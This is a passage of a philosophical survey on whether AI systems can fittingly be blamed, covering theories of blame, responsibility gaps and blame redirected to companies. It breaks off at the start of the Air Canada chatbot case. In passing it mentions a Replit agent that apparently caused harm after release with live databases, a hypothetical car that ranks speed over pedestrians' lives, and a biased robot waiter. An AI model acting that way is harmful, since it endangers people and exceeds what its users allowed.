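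The research supports her claim less than she suggests. Psychologists often class resentment as a kind of anger, and the study she cites found that angry faces elicit fear, which is different from accepting that the angry person is right. Still, the theory requires only that resentment produced guilt often enough, and few people would deny that it sometimes does.

She must also show that this effect helps explain why people still feel resentment, and she argues for this without data. Wrongdoing damages relationships, and a guilty wrongdoer who apologises and makes amends repairs them, which keeps a moral community together. Children who grow up in such a community learn to care about its values, and people who did not care about those values would not feel resentment when others violated them. This is plausible, but a similar argument could be made for fear, since people who dread each other's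 anger may also behave well enough for a community to last. That would not refute her, because a thing can have several functions, as the tongue does in eating and talking. But Wang's main objection starts from this possibility. If blame has several aims, it is unclear why this one should decide who is exempt.

On this account, blaming the dead is a mistake of the kind Austin described, because the dead cannot feel guilt and so are not suitable addressees. But resentment also represents its target as having shown ill will, which can be accurate about someone who was alive at the time. Macnamara suggests that this is why people find it natural to blame the dead. Her verdict is less comfortable than McKenna's, but it does not rely on an imagined meeting that could never happen.

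### Blame as a way to a shared understanding

Miranda Fricker (2014), in *What's the Point of Blame?*, looks for a basic form of blame that explains the others, rather than beginning with the question of who is exempt. People blame friends, strangers, governments and themselves, with or without fury, and she thinks a definition covering every case would contain little more than the finding of fault. The basic form she proposes is *Communicative Blame*, in which the wronged person lets the wrongdoer know, with feeling, that he is at fault.

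Fricker's example is a pair of neighbours who promised to look after your dog for a weekend and never walked him. When you accuse them, you perform an *illocutionary* act, something a speaker does in saying something, such as warning or accusing. Such an act fully succeeds only if the hearer recognises what the speaker is doing. If the neighbours recognise that you are blaming them but feel little, you have blamed them, but your blame has not achieved its point. Fricker takes that point to be remorse, a painful perception of the wrong one has done. Regretting the episode because you now refuse to water their plants would not be remorse.

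Remorse is valuable on this view because it brings the wrongdoer's moral understanding closer to the blamer's. Building on remarks by Bernard Williams, Fricker adds that blame can make the moral reasons that actually motivate the two people more alike. She attributes this aim to blame as a type of speech act, so the person shouting about the dog need not have it in mind. The blamer may adjust instead. An accused friend may persuade the accuser that she has made a fuss about nothing, and their understandings then converge without any remorse. Fricker is therefore less strict than Macnamara, who holds that the response blame seeks always involves an admission by the wrongdoer.

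In the draft lecture *Minimalist Blame*, Fricker (2025) drops her earlier assumption that an accusation needs an emotional charge to get the wrongdoer's attention. She now thinks that blame can be entirely calm, as when a newspaper reader blames a distant king for his country's corruption but feels nothing about it. She defines blame as a judgement that finds fault with someone, made from an "Active Accusatory Stance". The accusation distinguishes blame from merely noticing a fault, as when a passenger on a crowded bus notices that someone has not given up a seat and then goes back to her book. It also distinguishes blame from constructive criticism, such as a cookery teacher's remark that a pupil uses too much salt.

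Fricker's main example is the picnic in Jane Austen's *Emma*, where Emma makes a cruel joke about Miss Bates, a poor and talkative old friend. Mr Knightley reproaches her afterwards, and Emma tries to laugh it off. He concedes that Miss Bates can be ridiculous but insists that Emma should have shown her compassion because she is poor. Emma is miserable because she sees that he is right. Knightley changes Emma's understanding partly because he grants what is true in her defence. Fricker holds that a blamer who insisted on hearing his own view repeated back would not have reached a shared understanding.

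On the revised view, the blamer may be dispassionate, but the wrongdoer should still come to feel remorse. Fricker argues that this remorse cannot be a harm, because seeing the truth about one's own conduct is not a harm, however much it hurts. If so, she does not need basic desert, which McKenna uses to justify the pain of blame. But she also holds that accusation stings even when the accused person thinks it false and feels no remorse. That sting does not come from seeing a moral truth, so her argument does not cover it, and she still has to explain why people may inflict it.

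The new definition also accounts for the habit of blaming objects. A person who blames a slow laptop or a blunt knife finds fault with it but does not make an accusation, except in play, because such things "do not act and they could not feel its force". This explanation does not address machines that might act without feeling.

### Shoemaker's three kinds of responsibility

By 2015 Shoemaker no longer treated responsibility as a single status that a person has or lacks. In *Responsibility from the Margins* he argues that people respond to three different things in one another, and that someone may be open to one kind of response but not another. Matthew Talbert's (2016) review of the same title lays out the scheme. Suppose a manager reads out an employee's private message at a meeting to get a laugh.

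Colleagues may despise the manager as a cruel man. Disdain, like admiration, is a response to a person's character, and the kind of responsibility it involves is called *attributability*. To be responsible in this way, the manager needs only the cares and commitments that make up a character. He does not need to be able to see the force of moral reasons, so even a psychopath can deserve disdain for his cruelty. Animals and very young children may have no character in this sense.

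Someone may also ask the manager why he read the message out instead of keeping it to himself. This is *answerability*, which concerns his judgement, and the responses to it include approval and disapproval. For the question to be fair, he must have been able to see the considerations in favour of keeping the message to himself as reasons. Shoemaker connects this ability with regret about an alternative the person could have chosen. A person incapable of that regret is not answerable.

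The employee's own anger belongs to *accountability*, which concerns one person's regard for another. In Shoemaker's view, this anger demands that the manager take up her perspective and appreciate what he has done to her. Accountability therefore requires a capacity for empathy, because the wrongdoer must respond with feeling to the other person's perspective. Answerability also involves a feeling, regret, but a person can regret a choice without responding to anyone he has hurt.

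Shoemaker's empathy requirement may have become looser since 2007. Talbert quotes him as describing the capacity for empathy as either coming to see facts about other people's perspectives as possible reasons, or coming to feel what they feel. If either is enough, someone could be accountable by taking another person's perspective seriously without sharing that person's pain. But Shoemaker also writes that anger aims to make the offender appreciate the "emotional havoc" he has caused, and it is hard to picture someone doing that through intellect alone.

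The scheme narrows the conclusion of the communication argument. On the 2007 view, a psychopath who lacked empathy was not a responsible agent. On the 2015 view, he is only beyond accountability, and the people he has hurt may still despise him. Shoemaker also suggests that some autistic people are answerable, since they can weigh reasons, but not accountable, because they have difficulties with empathy. The studies that Stout cites count against this claim. The case of adults with mild intellectual disabilities is more convincing. It may be unfair to criticise such a person for a poor moral judgement but fair to expect her to feel what she has done to someone.

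Talbert doubts that anger always has such a demanding aim. People may feel something like anger simply because another intelligent being has treated them with unjustifiable cruelty, whether or not that being could ever discuss it with them. He thinks this is also blame. Victims of a committed torturer or slave-owner expect no recognition from him, yet their anger does not seem misplaced. Shoemaker can reply that such a man may have a dormant capacity for empathy, but his victims' anger seems unlikely to depend on it. In a later article, *Judgmental Alternatives, Empathy, and Moral Responsibility* (2018), Talbert argues that Shoemaker has not adequately justified the competences he attaches to each kind of responsibility, so the three kinds may not be as distinct as he hopes.

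### What each author requires

| Author | What blame does | What the target must be able to do | Must the target be able to feel something? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Watson | Demands reasonable regard | Understand the demand and, in his later work, reason and make peace with the blamer | He does not stress it, though he expects guilt |
| Darwall | Demands respect on the blamer's authority | Recognise that authority, treat the demand as a conclusive reason, and hold herself responsible | Only if guilt is more than acknowledgement |
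| Shoemaker (2007) | Makes a demand and urges the wrongdoer to feel what the victim feels | Recognise second-personal reasons and have identifying empathy | Yes |
| Shoemaker (2015), accountability only | Demands that the wrongdoer take up the victim's perspective | Treat that perspective as a source of reasons, or feel what the victim feels | Yes, unless taking the perspective is enough |
| Macnamara | Has the function of eliciting acknowledgement of fault | Feel guilt and express it in apology and amends | Yes |
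| Wallace | Communicates a response to the will behind an act | Understand that guilt and amends are the appropriate response | No |
| Fricker | Accuses the wrongdoer, to bring about a shared moral understanding | Recognise the accusation, discuss it, and come to remorse | Yes, for blame to achieve its point in full |

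## Blame as protest, which needs no reply from the wrongdoer

Victims often want to condemn a wrong even when the wrongdoer will never listen. Protest accounts build on this fact and hold that to blame someone is to stand up against what he did. Their defenders would reject Macnamara's comparison of blaming someone incapable of guilt with promising a donkey a carrot, because a protest, unlike a promise, may have a point for the victim and anyone else who hears it even if the one it is addressed to cannot receive it. But they still expect something of the wrongdoer, and what they expect matters a great deal for machines.

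### A past wrong as a standing claim

In *Articulating an Uncompromising Forgiveness*, Pamela Hieronymi (2001) asks how people can give up resentment without excusing the offence. She thinks a resentful victim judges that the act was a serious wrong, that the wrongdoer is a member of the moral community from whom others can expect better, and that the victim is someone whom nobody should treat this way. Giving up any of these judgments might end the resentment, but it would not be forgiveness. For example, someone who tells herself that she can't expect better of her brother has only lowered his standing.

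Hieronymi explains why it can make sense to protest against a wrong that is over. On her account, a past wrong makes a claim, namely "that you can be treated in this way, and that such treatment is acceptable". An apology, punishment, restitution or public condemnation can mark the act as wrong. If none of these has happened, the victim's resentment may be the only thing that does. A resentful victim protests against this claim rather than against the wrongdoer, so she need not want him to suffer.

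Later events can change the significance of earlier ones. After a spouse leaves, marriage vows no longer mean what they did, even if both people were sincere at the time. An apology similarly changes the significance of a wrong, because the offender withdraws the claim and resentment loses its point. The offender cannot change it alone, since the meaning of the act also depends on other people, and the victim has to accept the apology. Hieronymi suggests that a victim with strong support from her community might be able to forgive without an apology. So on Hieronymi's account, a reply from the wrongdoer is valuable, but the protest makes sense without it.

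Hieronymi's requirements concern the original act. An event makes a claim only if someone is its author, because an action carries meaning by revealing its author's evaluations. People don't resent accidents, and anyone who resented a landslide would be crediting nature with moral sensibility. They also seldom resent harm done by children or the "psychologically infirm", whose claims carry too little weight. The wrongdoer may therefore be unable or unwilling to answer, but he must be able to make moral statements through his actions and must count as a moral peer. A judgment can be accurate even if the person judged never hears it, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that for Hieronymi blame is primarily a judgment, whereas for R. Jay Wallace it is primarily an emotion.

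### Wrongdoers who cannot be moved

Talbert (2012), in *Moral Competence, Moral Blame, and Protest*, argues that people who cannot grasp moral reasons at all may still be open to blame if they guide their conduct by their own judgments about reasons. Suppose a psychopath beats a man for his wallet, knowing that the man will suffer but judging that this is no reason to stop. The victim can object to that judgment even if the psychopath could never come to see it as mistaken. Talbert writes that such protest "is meant largely for the protester and for his fellow sufferers", and that it can make sense even if it will convert nobody.

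Talbert (2013), in *Unwitting Wrongdoers and the Role of Moral Disagreement in Blame*, similarly argues that someone who does not know that her act is wrong can be blameworthy, even if her ignorance is not her fault. A slave-owner who sincerely believed that slavery was permissible still knew what he was doing to the people he held. Blameworthiness does require the ability to weigh reasons and act on the result.

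Wrongdoers like these are the strongest case for protest accounts, because their victims' anger does not seem to depend on whether the wrongdoers have some buried capacity for guilt. Macnamara could say that the victims are entitled to protest but that their protest is not blame. But the victims would still be angry, and we would still need to know whether their anger rests on a mistake about the kind of being that hurt them.

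Angela Smith keeps more of the communicative view. In a passage that Altehenger and Menges (2024) quote in *The Point of Blaming AI Systems*, she gives blame two aims. One is to put on record that the victim deserved better, and the other is to get the wrongdoer, other members of the moral community, or both to acknowledge it. Smith's blamer is easier to satisfy than the parent in Macnamara's example, since it may be enough that bystanders agree the act was wrong. But Smith also thinks that to blame someone is, in part, to judge her blameworthy and to challenge a moral claim implicit in her conduct. Blame therefore requires the wrongdoer's conduct to contain such a claim, even if she is unable to acknowledge anything.

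Derk Pereboom denies that anyone deserves blame in McKenna's basic sense, so he needs an account of blame that doesn't rely on desert. In *The Stance of Moral Protest*, a chapter of his 2021 book *Wrongdoing and the Moral Emotions*, he proposes that to blame is to take up a stance of protest that does not suppose the wrongdoer deserves pain. His reasons for taking this stance are all forward-looking: the wrongdoer's moral formation, reconciliation, protection from further wrongs, and restoring the victim's integrity. He stipulates that guilt involves the thought that one basically deserves to suffer, and recommends regret instead, which is painful but involves no such thought. Forgiving someone then means giving up the protest. He also thinks that this stance, together with non-retributive emotions, is enough to sustain personal relationships.

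Pereboom requires that the wrongdoer be answerable. *Free Will Skeptics Can Have Their Basic Desert and Eat It Too* explains that answerability depends on responsiveness to reasons, not on free will. In examples from *Free Will Skepticism and Obligation Skepticism*, a commentary on his earlier work, the blamer asks the wrongdoer to explain her reasoning, tells her that the act was wrong and asks her to work on the disposition behind it. This resembles McKenna's conversation more than Talbert's solidarity among victims. Of Pereboom's four reasons for blame, moral formation and reconciliation require a wrongdoer who can respond, but protecting people and restoring a victim's integrity may not.

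### Wang's pluralist challenge

If people blame in order to protest as well as to communicate with the wrongdoer, the communication argument is incomplete. Wang objects that its defenders have not explained why communication, rather than some other aim of blame, should decide who is exempt from blame.

Wang separates the intentional, functional and normative senses of "aim" by analogy with a debate about what it means to say that belief aims at truth. On the normative reading, the argument starts from the premise that blame is appropriate only toward those who can take part in moral communication. Wang thinks this premise is too close to the conclusion, because anyone who doubts that responsible agents need communicative capacities will also doubt the premise. It also fits badly with Watson's project, because Watson wanted to justify exemptions from within the practice of blaming, and such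 a norm may need a justification from outside that practice.

On the intentional reading, the premise is about what blamers typically intend. But people also blame to stand up for themselves, to show that they share their community's values, or to vent. Wang imagines Matt, whose therapist has told him that practising anger could relieve his stress. Matt blames a friend for breaking a promise, mainly for the sake of his own health. Even if he also intends to convey a demand, it is unclear why that secondary purpose should settle whether his friend is a responsible agent.

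Wang thinks the functional reading, which Macnamara adopts, is the most promising. Macnamara grants that resentment has functions besides eliciting an acknowledgement of fault, such as preparing the person who feels it to respond to her surroundings. Wang adds another function, which is to signal to others that the blamer is committed to a norm and good at noticing when someone breaks it. A psychopath can pick up this signal without being able to feel guilt. So an argument of the same form as Macnamara's would make the ability to receive such signals a condition of responsible agency, and nothing would explain why Macnamara's condition matters more. Brink and Nelkin (2024) also list identifying breaches of norms among the functions of blame, alongside moral communication.

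Fricker offers a possible answer, since she treats communicative blame as the basic form and explains the other kinds through it. But even if she is right to explain them this way, the other kinds need not meet the same conditions as the basic form. Similarly, writing developed as a way of recording speech, but a writer can address readers who are not yet born.

Wang considers three ways to repair the argument. The *conjunctive* repair, which counts someone as a responsible agent only if blaming her would fit all the functions of blame, is too strict. A ring can indicate that its wearer is married, and it can also be decoration, but nobody would object to an unmarried model wearing one in a fashion show. Similarly, in Wang's example, Erin's boss, Pam, keeps giving her unpaid extra work. Pam is so attached to the motto "there is no such a thing as too much work" that she cannot acknowledge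 any wrongdoing. Erin's blame still seems appropriate, because it signals her commitment to fair treatment.

The *disjunctive* repair requires only that blame fit one of its functions. This is too weak, since psychopaths would count as responsible agents, and so would young children who can notice a signal but cannot yet feel guilt.

Wang prefers a *context-specific* repair. Someone is a responsible agent in a given kind of context only to the extent that blaming her would fit the functions that are significant there. Convention, shared expectations and the morally important features of the situation help determine which functions those are. Communication usually matters between friends, who expect a complaint to start a conversation, but it matters much less between Erin and Pam, whose workplace is unjust and who have very unequal power to make themselves heard. Wang thinks communication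 can keep a special place in the theory because it matters in so many contexts.

The repair works better for rings than for people, because whether a ring is suitable depends on the occasion, while whether Pam is a responsible agent seems to depend on Pam. Suppose an old friend confronts her on Sunday about how she treats her staff. Communication matters here, so her inability to acknowledge fault counts against her being a responsible agent. When Erin blames her on Monday, signalling matters most, and Pam may be fully responsible, though nothing about her has changed overnight. Wang cites Manuel Vargas's view that responsible agency is "patchy", but Vargas means that a person's own capacities vary with her circumstances, as when someone notices other people's feelings at home but not at work. This does not support the idea that her status as a responsible agent varies with what the people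 around her expect blame to achieve.

Wang's repair also exempts no one when blame is meant for onlookers. If Erin complains about Pam to her colleagues, the colleagues have to receive the signal, and Pam needs no capacity at all. Lemkin's posts on X about the Replit agent were of this kind. Even if the agent was an unsuitable addressee in the chat window, blaming it in those posts could fit the function that mattered there. Wang offers only a necessary condition, so he is not committed to saying that the agent was responsible in that setting. But he then needs something else to explain why a program or a toddler is exempt when blame is meant for onlookers. Hieronymi can explain this by saying that what they do makes no claim of sufficient weight. Wang's challenge is therefore more convincing than his repair.

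### Altehenger and Menges on blaming AI systems

Hannah Altehenger and Leonhard Menges argue that it can make sense to blame machines because blame has a variety of functions. They consider only AI systems that are agents in the philosopher Christian List's minimal sense. Such systems have states that represent how things are and states that encode goals, and they can act on the two together. Altehenger and Menges assume that many existing systems qualify. Toddlers and many animals do too, so minimal agency does not settle whether something is blameworthy.

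By a "function" they mean something blame does, and a valuable function is a good effect. They argue that if blaming a certain kind of entity would still have enough of these good effects, people have a *pro tanto* reason to do it, meaning a reason that other reasons may outweigh. They then ask which effects remain when the target is a machine.

They think retribution does not. They reject the idea that harming the guilty is in any way good, and they also doubt that blame could harm a machine. It would have to cause painful experiences, frustrate a desire, set back an interest or lower the quality of a life, and none of these seems likely with current or near-future systems.

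Blame can change an AI system's behaviour if the system can register the blame and learn from it. A human supervisor might review the complaints and reprogram the system, or the system might learn from them automatically. A machine would have some advantages over people, since it would not relapse through weakness of will or start blaming others in return. For a language model, a lasting change would depend on the developer using the complaints in later training.

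Blame can also start a conversation about whether an act was wrong. Altehenger and Menges think current systems cannot take part in one because they cannot explain or justify what they did. In a note, they extend this to language models such as ChatGPT and add that it is unclear whether such a model can ask for or receive forgiveness. People can still have the conversation with one another, as they do about the wrongs of American slaveholders and German Nazis, although the perpetrators are dead. Even though these discussions cannot improve the perpetrators, they help people recognise moral reasons and avoid similar wrongs.

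Altehenger and Menges's main example is a self-driving car that prioritizes getting its customers home quickly over the safety of pedestrians. People can discuss what is wrong with this, and pedestrians can protest against it, just as they could protest against a dictator who will never learn of their protest. Blame also signals what the blamer cares about and assures victims of her support. Onlookers can learn from angry reactions because these are partly automatic and hard to fake. Altehenger and Menges also imagine a robot waiter that serves white customers first, and suggest that people who saw this would want to show that they reject racism and support the customers it ignored.

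The remaining function comes from Scanlon, who understands blame as changing one's attitudes toward someone who has damaged a relationship. In Kazuo Ishiguro's novel *The Remains of the Day*, the butler Stevens is responsible for the staff plan. An employer who found the plan careless might give the job to someone else. If a program did the planning and began to neglect it to search the internet for bargains, its users would similarly stop relying on it. Altehenger and Menges point out that people also revise their relationships with companies, charities and pets, so the other party need not be human.

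They do not claim that any AI system is blameworthy, and agree that blame is fully appropriate only when its target is blameworthy. But they argue that the usual moral objection to blaming someone who is not blameworthy is that it hurts her unfairly. If blame cannot hurt a machine, this objection does not apply, and the good effects of blaming the machine may be enough to justify doing so. They accept that this might distract people from a guilty designer or company, but reply that this is one reason to weigh against the others.

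### What a protest against a machine is about

The comparison with the dead supports only part of this conclusion. A dead slaveholder can no longer answer, but by treating people as property he made a claim about their worth. His example shows that blame needs no reply from its target, but not that blame is possible without an author who made a claim. A machine that could never have made one is more like Hieronymi's accident than like the slaveholder. The comparison also assumes an answer to the separate question of whether a machine's conduct can convey disregard.

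The good effects they describe do not depend on that answer, which is a weakness in the argument. After a flood, people might rail at the river, and doing so could show solidarity with the families who lost their homes and might teach everyone how much they care about one another's safety. If effects like these gave a reason to blame, there would be a *pro tanto* reason to blame rivers. Altehenger and Menges discuss only minimal agents, but that is their choice of topic, and their premise about good effects does not require it.

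They could answer that the car, unlike the river, has priorities, and that ranking speed above people's lives is objectionable in itself. This is a better reply, because it gives them something to protest against. But if engineers chose that ranking, the car's conduct reveals the engineers' evaluations, and in Hieronymi's terms the claim is theirs. Someone who objects to a shop sign that says "No foreigners" may point at the sign, but her protest is against the shopkeeper. Similarly, the pedestrians' protest is against the people who decided that speed mattered more than their safety, and who can change the car.

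The harder case is a ranking that emerged in training without anyone choosing it. The engineers may have been careless, which is a different wrong from deciding that pedestrians matter less than punctuality. At first, the car's behaviour may not express anyone's evaluation. But if the company keeps the car on the road after learning that it endangers pedestrians, the company is making a claim about their worth, and they can protest against that claim.

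Some of the other functions still apply only because Altehenger and Menges use "blame" so broadly. They stay neutral about its nature and count calm changes in a relationship as blame. Users who replace a bad staff-planning program have changed their attitude to it, but so has anyone who returns a faulty kettle. Fricker's later definition requires an accusation, so by that definition neither need be blaming anything. The signalling function has a different problem. According to Wang's summary of Shoemaker and Vargas, who developed the signalling theory, blame signals that the blamer is both committed to norms and good at detecting breaches of them. A man who berates a car for its callousness shows that he cares about pedestrians, but onlookers who think cars cannot be callous will doubt his judgment.

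The claim that harmless blame needs less justification also overlooks that such blame can be mistaken. A woman who hides her resentment of an innocent neighbour does him no harm, but she is still mistaken about him. Altehenger and Menges can accept this, since they distinguish useful blame from fitting blame. They have then shown that people may benefit from a response that does not fit its target. Darwall would say that such benefits are the wrong kind of reason for holding anyone responsible.

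### Whether blaming robots is irrational and wrong

Others argue that people should not blame machines at all. One argument concerns social robots, machines that take over roles only people used to fill. According to this argument, blaming a robot is morally wrong in itself and also violates the rational constraints on blame and on related responses such as resentment, forgiveness and punishment. The worry is that people will lose moral practices that they can rationally justify.

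The charge of irrationality is hard to answer if blame consists of resentment. Resentment represents its target as having shown ill will or disregard, so resenting a robot that is capable of neither is an error, like fearing a harmless spider, even if the resentment has benefits. Altehenger and Menges could reply that people can protest without resentment, as Pereboom's stance shows, since it does not depend on retributive anger. This answers only part of the charge, because Pereboom's protest still responds to wrongdoing by someone who is responsive to reasons, which would exclude a robot that is not. Another reply is that a machine might one day meet the constraints. List, whom Altehenger and Menges cite, sees no reason in principle why an AI system could not be a moral agent. The charge would then hold only for robots that do not meet the conditions, whatever they are.

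The claim that blaming robots is wrong in itself needs a different defence, since many irrational responses wrong nobody. The robot is not an obvious victim if blame cannot harm it. Blame might instead harm the people the robot injured, if its makers escape attention, or everyone who relies on the practice of blame, if that practice no longer makes sense. But these effects occur only in some cases, so they cannot show that blaming robots is wrong in itself.

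Hieronymi's account suggests a better argument. If resentment affirms the wrongdoer's moral standing, then anyone who sincerely resents a robot treats it as a moral peer of the person it injured. A victim might reasonably find that insulting, particularly if the company's spokesman proposed it. The argument does not apply to a pedestrian who shouts at a driverless car that has just missed her, because she need not believe that the car is anyone's peer.

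## Addressing the blame to developers and deployers instead

A pedestrian who protests against a self-driving car may find that her complaint is really against the engineers who ranked speed above her safety. Some philosophers would treat most blame for AI systems this way. They reason that if blame is a way of seeking a reply, people should address it to someone who can give one, and every system has people who decided to build it, sell it or switch it on. Lemkin's complaint about Replit reached such a person when Masad answered it.

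The argument depends on the claims that blame is appropriate only toward those capable of uptake, that AI systems are not capable of it, and that their developers and deployers are. Communicative theorists will accept the first claim. The other two need more support, and even if both are true, a developer may have done nothing wrong.

### Exempting the machine

Tollon (2022), in *Responsibility gaps and the reactive attitudes*, argues that people should take Strawson's objective attitude toward AI systems. He tests the systems against Shoemaker's three kinds of responsibility. One of these, attributability, requires a character made up of cares and commitments. Tollon thinks that current AI systems care about nothing, and that any values they stand for come from the people who designed and deployed them.

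Tollon's discussion of accountability compares two kinds of anger. Someone who misses a sale on running shoes because of an error on her phone is angry that the phone frustrated her plans. The other kind, which he calls agential anger, is a complaint that another agent failed to take one's interests into account. He argues that agential anger does not fit AI systems because they cannot weigh anyone's interests or take up the perspective of the people they harm.

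Answerability requires judgement. Tollon grants that engineers may be able to trace how a system arrived at an output, but he distinguishes this from a justification, which appeals to standards outside the system, such as the law. A doctor may use a diagnostic program's output as information, but the doctor has to justify the treatment. Tollon does see some value in the philosopher Daniel Tigard's proposal for "technological answerability". For example, Netflix could tell a viewer whether it recommended a show because of what she had watched or because of a sponsorship deal. Such answers might satisfy people, and Tollon worries that companies could use them to gloss over ethical problems in a system's design.

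Tollon's discussion of answerability was published a few months before ChatGPT appeared. Language models now routinely produce text that defends an output by appealing to fairness or the law, so his claim that AI can offer only technical explanations needs an argument that this text does not express reasons the model acted on. His claims about caring and regard do not have this problem, though someone who thinks a model's conduct can express an attitude will dispute them.

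Tollon also shows why exempting the machine from blame is not enough. When a self-driving car hits someone, bystanders may look for a driver to be angry with and find none. If nobody thinks the car is a fitting target either, the bystanders have no one to direct their anger at. Tollon denies that this is a responsibility gap in the strict sense, but the bystanders still need to find someone who did wrong, or who at least owes them an answer.

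### Answering without being at fault

When an AI system causes harm, it may be that nobody is at fault. Vallor and Vierkant (2024), in *Find the Gap*, trace this worry to Andreas Matthias, who in 2004 described a "responsibility gap" for machines that learn. Engineers cannot fully predict what such a machine will do, even when it works as designed. Matthias thought it wrong to hold them morally responsible for a harm they could not have foreseen or prevented, but holding nobody responsible also seems unjust.

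Developers and deployers may be open to blame because they chose to use a machine they knew to be unpredictable. Critics answer that refusing to use such machines would mean giving up their benefits, which may include greater safety overall. This answer justifies using a system that is safer than the people it replaces, but it is a much weaker defense for a company that releases an agent before separating test databases from live ones.

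The philosopher Maximilian Kiener has proposed two ways of finding someone to answer for a harm when nobody is at fault. First, a person can take responsibility for an AI system's action afterwards, even if nobody could otherwise have blamed her for it. Second, a person can be under *strict answerability*, which means she owes others a response for a harm although she was not at fault. This idea is modelled on strict liability in law, under which a manufacturer may have to pay for a defective product even if it was not careless.

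People already accept something like this in ordinary life. Vallor and Vierkant imagine someone who borrows a friend's car and returns it damaged because a passing car hit it while it was parked. The borrower didn't cause the damage, but she still owes her friend an account of what happened and perhaps some help with the police report. Tollon recalls Bernard Williams's example of a lorry driver who kills a child through no fault of his own. Nobody should blame the driver, but people would expect him to feel regret, and he might go to the family to apologise or console them.

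The two replies differ from the uptake that communicative theorists describe, since neither the borrower nor the driver can sincerely admit a fault. The borrower can explain and the driver can express sorrow, but Macnamara would not count either reply as acknowledging wrongdoing. Strict answerability therefore redirects only one part of blame, the demand for an answer. That part may matter most to many victims, but Vallor and Vierkant, following the legal philosopher Antony Duff, point out that an injured person may have no interest in an explanation and may want an apology, a remedy or a reform.

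Strict answerability also gives a company that was at fault an attractive way to avoid blame. It can say that it "takes responsibility" and pay for the damage without ever discussing whether anyone was careless. A victim who accepts this is compensated, but the company has not answered her complaint that it wronged her.

In other work, Kiener argues that AI creates an abundance of responsible people rather than a responsibility gap, and that the difficulty is dealing with so many of them. If he is right, the victim has many people to address, but each of them can reasonably suggest that she address someone else.

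### The vulnerability gap

Vallor and Vierkant think the debate about foresight and control has missed what is distinctive about AI. People often act without knowing their real reasons, and psychologists have found biases and situational influences that people don't consciously control. Vallor and Vierkant admit that researchers still dispute how well some of these findings replicate. But they argue that if gaps in knowledge and control removed responsibility, people would seldom be responsible for anything.

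They adopt Manuel Vargas and Victoria McGeer's view that blame helps people become more responsible. On this view, being a responsible agent is a skill, like mountain biking, that people maintain with the help of other people's reactions. Even if a person could not have foreseen the harm she caused, her victim's indignation may lead her to take more care, but only if it affects her. Blame works between people who are *vulnerable* to each other, because the victim can suffer from what the agent does and the agent can suffer shame, guilt or exclusion in return.

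Vallor and Vierkant compare two misdiagnoses, each of which leaves a patient permanently disabled. In the first, a doctor examines the patient and misses the disease, and cannot say why even in hindsight. Both know that she must answer for it, and the patient's pain may lead the doctor to check her guesses with a colleague more often. In the second, the patient uploads test results to an automatic system. The team working on the system includes software engineers, data scientists and a medical professional, who only occasionally checks samples of its diagnoses. None of them has met the patient, who has no idea whom to address.

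The patient's anger can't hurt the machine, and it never reaches the team members it could hurt. Vallor and Vierkant call this the *vulnerability gap*. They argue that the gap comes from how the work is organised, using a third version of the story in which the same doctor invented, built and runs the system alone. She understands the faulty diagnosis no better than the team did, but everyone can see that she must answer to the patient.

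An airline desk agent has the opposite problem. She faces a stranded passenger's anger, but a computer has already rebooked him and she can do little except point him to an app. Both of them know that the anger is misdirected. Vallor and Vierkant think she suffers a moral injury of her own, because the situation calls for her help and she has no power to give it. A company can therefore arrange its work so that the employees exposed to blame are never the ones who could act on it.

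This is a serious difficulty for redirection, since the people behind a system may be almost as hard to reach as the system itself. Vallor and Vierkant acknowledge that the gap is older than AI and resembles the one between corporations and the people their decisions affect, but they think automation makes it worse by breaking up actions that one person used to carry out. Their cases are imaginary, so they show how such a gap could arise rather than how common it is. Their third version also suggests a partial remedy: if the hospital gave one doctor the duty to meet injured patients and the power to withdraw the system, the patient would know whom to address.

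They propose no solution of their own and doubt that better corporate character would be one. Staff at a virtuous but heavily automated organisation might still be able to offer only a sincere statement of regret.

### Whether a company can feel guilty

A victim who cannot identify the person responsible can still blame the company, which has policies, plans and budgets and continues to exist when employees leave. But on the stricter communicative theories, the target of blame must be able to feel guilt. If that requirement exempts a chatbot, it may also exempt the company that made it.

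Shoemaker accepts something close to this in *Blameworthy but Unblamable* (2019). A corporation may act with poor regard for others, and so be blameworthy. But the angry blame he associates with accountability calls for empathy, which a corporation cannot feel. People who are angry at a firm for poisoning their river may therefore be responding accurately to what it did, yet seeking empathy that it can never provide.

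Gunnar Björnsson and Kendy Hess take the opposite view in *Corporate Crocodile Tears?* (2017). They agree that a moral agent needs reactive attitudes of its own, so employees feeling ashamed of their company is not enough. But they argue that nothing essential to guilt prevents a corporate agent from having it. An account like theirs focuses on the role guilt plays. A company with its own form of guilt would treat the wrong as its own, keep returning to it when it would rather move on, and be disposed to make amends and act differently, even if none of its employees felt guilty.

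Shoemaker can reply that this leaves out what victims want. A firm might do all of this without anyone in it feeling anything, and a bereaved mother could reasonably think that it still had not grasped what it did to her. The everyday practice of blaming companies better supports Björnsson and Hess. People distinguish a firm that pays because a court ordered it to from one that reopens its own files, and they treat the second as having taken the complaint seriously.

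The redirection argument faces a problem whether or not uptake has to be felt. If it does, neither a company nor a machine can give it, and redirecting blame to the company only replaces one unsuitable addressee with another. If a functional counterpart of guilt is enough, defenders of redirection can no longer exempt machines just because they feel nothing, and would have to show that machines lack the functional counterpart too.

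A defender of blaming companies instead of models can point out that a company can keep a record of a complaint, act on it years later and spend money to put things right, while a model's apology is normally lost when the conversation ends. People who understand why the complaint matters also take part in the company's decisions. But the differences in memory and compensation depend on the limits of current systems. If an engineer built a system with a lasting memory and a compensation budget, the defender would have to rely on the understanding of the people involved.

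### Whether an officer can reply for the company

A natural solution is to have a person speak for the company. A named officer can understand the complaint, feel bad about it, and commit the company to doing something. Together, the officer and the company seem to supply everything that uptake requires.

They do so only if she knows what happened and has the authority to admit fault and promise changes, an authority the airline desk agent lacks. She can feel guilty if she made or approved the bad decision. If she joined the firm last month, she may feel sorry for the victims or ashamed of her employer, but she has no wrong of her own to feel guilty about. Her apology can still be the company's apology, just as a head of government can apologise for what an earlier government did.

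On a strict theory such as Macnamara's, uptake is complete only when the speaker was personally at fault. Otherwise, one party gives the acknowledgement and another has the feeling, if anyone does. A theory that requires only understanding and amends can be satisfied more often. On that view, the sincerity of a corporate apology depends less on the speaker's emotions than on what the company does next, which outsiders can check. The three cases below show how often companies fail to meet even this lower standard, and how much depends on who or what delivers the reply.

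### Air Canada's chatbot

In November 2022, after a grandmother's death, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. The chatbot answered that customers could apply for the reduced fare within 90 days of buying a ticket, but it linked to the airline's actual policy, which did not allow claims after the journey. Moffatt bought full-price tickets, flew, and then applied for the reduced fare, but Air Canada refused.

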